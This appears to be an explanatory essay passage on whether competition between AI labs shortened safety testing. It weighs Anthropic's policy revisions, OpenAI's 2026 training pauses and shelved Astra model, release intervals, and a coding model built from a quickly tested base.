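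Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was never firm, since from 2024 it had let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

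An earlier revision is better evidence of how hurry affects testing. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this to six months because teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It had finished its latest round three days late and found the extra time made the tests better. The tight schedule reduced the quality of testing, but Anthropic's own safety policy had set that schedule, not pressure from a rival.

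### The pauses of 2026

Labs sometimes put caution ahead of speed, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited July's security incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant amount of research on Astra and on hacking also stayed paused until it could meet a tougher security standard.

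Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, also after security incidents. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, and Reuters reported that after internal safety tests the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

The August pause had no visible effect on OpenAI's release dates. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after the announcement and 56 days after the previous flagship, compared with 77 days between the two flagships before it. OpenAI had probably done most of Astra's training before the pause, so a two-week delay would be more likely to affect later models.

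OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra lengthened the gap between its flagship releases. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A mid-October release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have split that interval into gaps of about 42 and 33 days. OpenAI gave up a flagship release for safety reasons, which a lab that put speed above all else would not do. However, it kept selling the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and rivals released new flagships in October and November.

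Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists cynical explanations for the pauses: the leading labs want to keep others out, want to control their spending before going public, or have run out of computing power. He also takes seriously the possibility that what the labs saw alarmed them. A shortage of computing power could explain a pause in training, but it is a less convincing explanation for why OpenAI shelved a model it had already built and tested.

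Both companies also slowed down after something had gone wrong, when governments and customers were watching. This shows that they will accept some delay once a danger is obvious, but we can infer much less from it about how carefully they test an ordinary point release, where a lab could most easily save a few days without anyone noticing.

### Coding models and Anthropic

The most direct link between shorter testing and a coding model is o3, which testers had only days to evaluate. OpenAI built its 2025 coding model codex-1 from o3, so codex-1 could have inherited any problem they missed for lack of time. Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. Even if codex-1 did inherit a problem, that would not show that OpenAI hurried testing because of Claude.

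OpenAI delayed full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex for 19 days because of the model's hacking abilities. This is the best-documented decision about a coding model, and it points towards caution. Even if rivalry with Anthropic affected the launch date, it didn't stop OpenAI from delaying the riskier kind of access.

The clearest evidence about Anthropic is that rivals influenced its policy, but its example could also have made other labs less careful. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one, many of them modelled on it. They worry that some will use Anthropic's February change as an excuse to weaken their own. If that happened, Anthropic's policy would have reduced caution across the industry, rather than Claude's lead in coding.
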